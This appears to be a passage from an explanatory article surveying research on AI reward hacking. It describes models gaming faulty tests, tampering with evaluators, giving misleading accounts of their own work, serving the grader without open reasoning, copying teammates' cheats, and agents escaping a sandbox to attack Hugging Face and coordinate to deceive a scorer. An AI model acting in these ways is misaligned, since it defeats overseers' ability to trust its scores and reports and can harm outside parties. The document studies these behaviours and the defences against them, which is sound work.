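| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 recognized every run of a benchmark as a test, the benchmark could measure a cheating rate of 7% for a model that would otherwise cheat in 34% of runs. The sentence might also have worked by making it clear that the model's conduct mattered as well as its score, much as clearer instructions might change how a careful employee behaves.

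The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from one environment, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested this sentence would be the most informative change to try. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave both models the same score. Small differences on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence of which model is more honest.

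Fable 5.2 also gave misleading accounts of its work. Its descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, so peralice at first suspected that the automatic graders were raising false alarms, but the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code. A monitor that relied on the descriptions would have missed the cheating. Similarly, after Google's misapplied penalty, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed many shortcuts.

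### Does training teach models to serve the grader?

A model can cheat out of habit, without representing how it will be scored. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether models instead learn to work out what their grader rewards and then do it, which they call reward-seeking. This motive could lead to gaming, tampering or good work. A reward-seeker resembles the hedonistic agent of the 2016 theorem, which had a strong incentive to replace its utility function.

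Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to satisfy the grader and one that wants to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behavior and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
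2. They generated a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

The measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = rate of the behavior when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might then have recognized that it was being tested and chosen what it thought the testers wanted.

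In one task, the model could complete its work only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. The researchers tested two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
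| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader's preferences, whatever they were. If its developers had tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty, they would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or leadership during training. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership. This suggests that training did not simply make the model more responsive to any preference it had read about.

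To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. A version trained to cheat on tests was more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the unmodified model, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

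The results apply to unreleased checkpoints on a limited set of tasks, and safety training might reduce the effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's judgments earns full reward, leaving nothing for training to correct.

The o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but 39% to 42% of transcripts ended in an action aimed at the grader. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without any open reasoning about the grader.

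### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams and can see one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the agent did not change the test.

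When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The agents were responding to information about the scoring rule, as a reward-seeker would, but the experiment does not show their motive.

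Examples had a larger effect. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #4*, 2026). In a separate experiment, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheating.

Vaid then connected 256 agents in networks and planted a violation. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, although warnings from honest agents limited the spread. Behavior also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

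Tampering can spread in the same way. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models with a vulnerable evaluator until they learned to make it report false passes. The researchers then gave other models some of these submissions as reference material for new tasks. They counted a submission as tampering only if it contained a known method, passed the vulnerable evaluator and failed a stricter one.

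| Model that saw ten submissions | Rate of tampering |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

These submissions came from the more influential of two source models. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 18.6% with the other source model, which used a different method. On hard tasks, tampering sometimes continued after the source model had left, because later agents copied one another.

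Fewer submissions contained tampering when the agent or a separate model reviewed the code, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. A secure evaluator would address the cause more directly, because if tampering never produces a pass, a team that shares only passing submissions has no successful examples of it to copy.

### Experiments and everyday use

Most of these experiments made cheating easy or gave the models a reason to try it. This is useful for studying how tampering works, but it can exaggerate how common tampering is. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI tried many ways of training small models on tasks with exploitable flaws and found that the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws.

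Reports from users avoid this problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model labeled 1,566 of them as overeager agents, 217 as reward hacking, 45 as test tampering and 24 as self-modification. Nobody has verified the incidents. The figures also do not give a rate, because the total number of tasks that agents carried out is unknown, and users are unlikely to report tampering that they never noticed.

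The reports show that people encounter apparent tampering outside experiments, and the experiments show that models can tamper under known conditions. Neither supports a precise estimate of how often tampering happens in ordinary use, but a designer may not need one to decide whether to add a lock. If a lock makes runs about 30% longer, even occasional tampering could justify the lock wherever a false score would lead to a damaging decision.

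### What a lock leaves open

Hu and colleagues' stricter evaluator ran the submitted code in a separate process and checked the answers directly, which blocked all three tampering methods they studied. Some submissions from the Qwen models still passed, but most of these contained hard-coded answers to particular tests and would have failed on other inputs.

A designer therefore needs different checks for each. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three checks on programming tasks. One detects edits to the test files, which catches tampering. Another runs extra tests the agent has not seen, to expose code written only to pass the known tests. The third has a language model judge whether the solution is genuine. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, while the extra tests added little. But the judge is a learned evaluator, so it could become less accurate if developers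 trained an agent against it.

Blocking an agent's access to existing answers can make its score more accurate. Gui cites an analysis by the software company Cursor, which found that one frontier model had retrieved most of its successful fixes instead of working them out. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor cut off access to the project's history and the web.

The fruitless searches in Gui's experiment show that locks do not remove the tendency to cheat. They wasted time, and on a computer with weaker isolation, they could have reached other projects or stored passwords. Recording failed attempts gives developers a warning they would not get from the score alone.

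A lock can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them offline, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. These agents were working on hacking tasks, so they were unusually well placed to escape. The lock in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment has not been tested against such agents, and its perfect record against two small models does not show that it would stop them.
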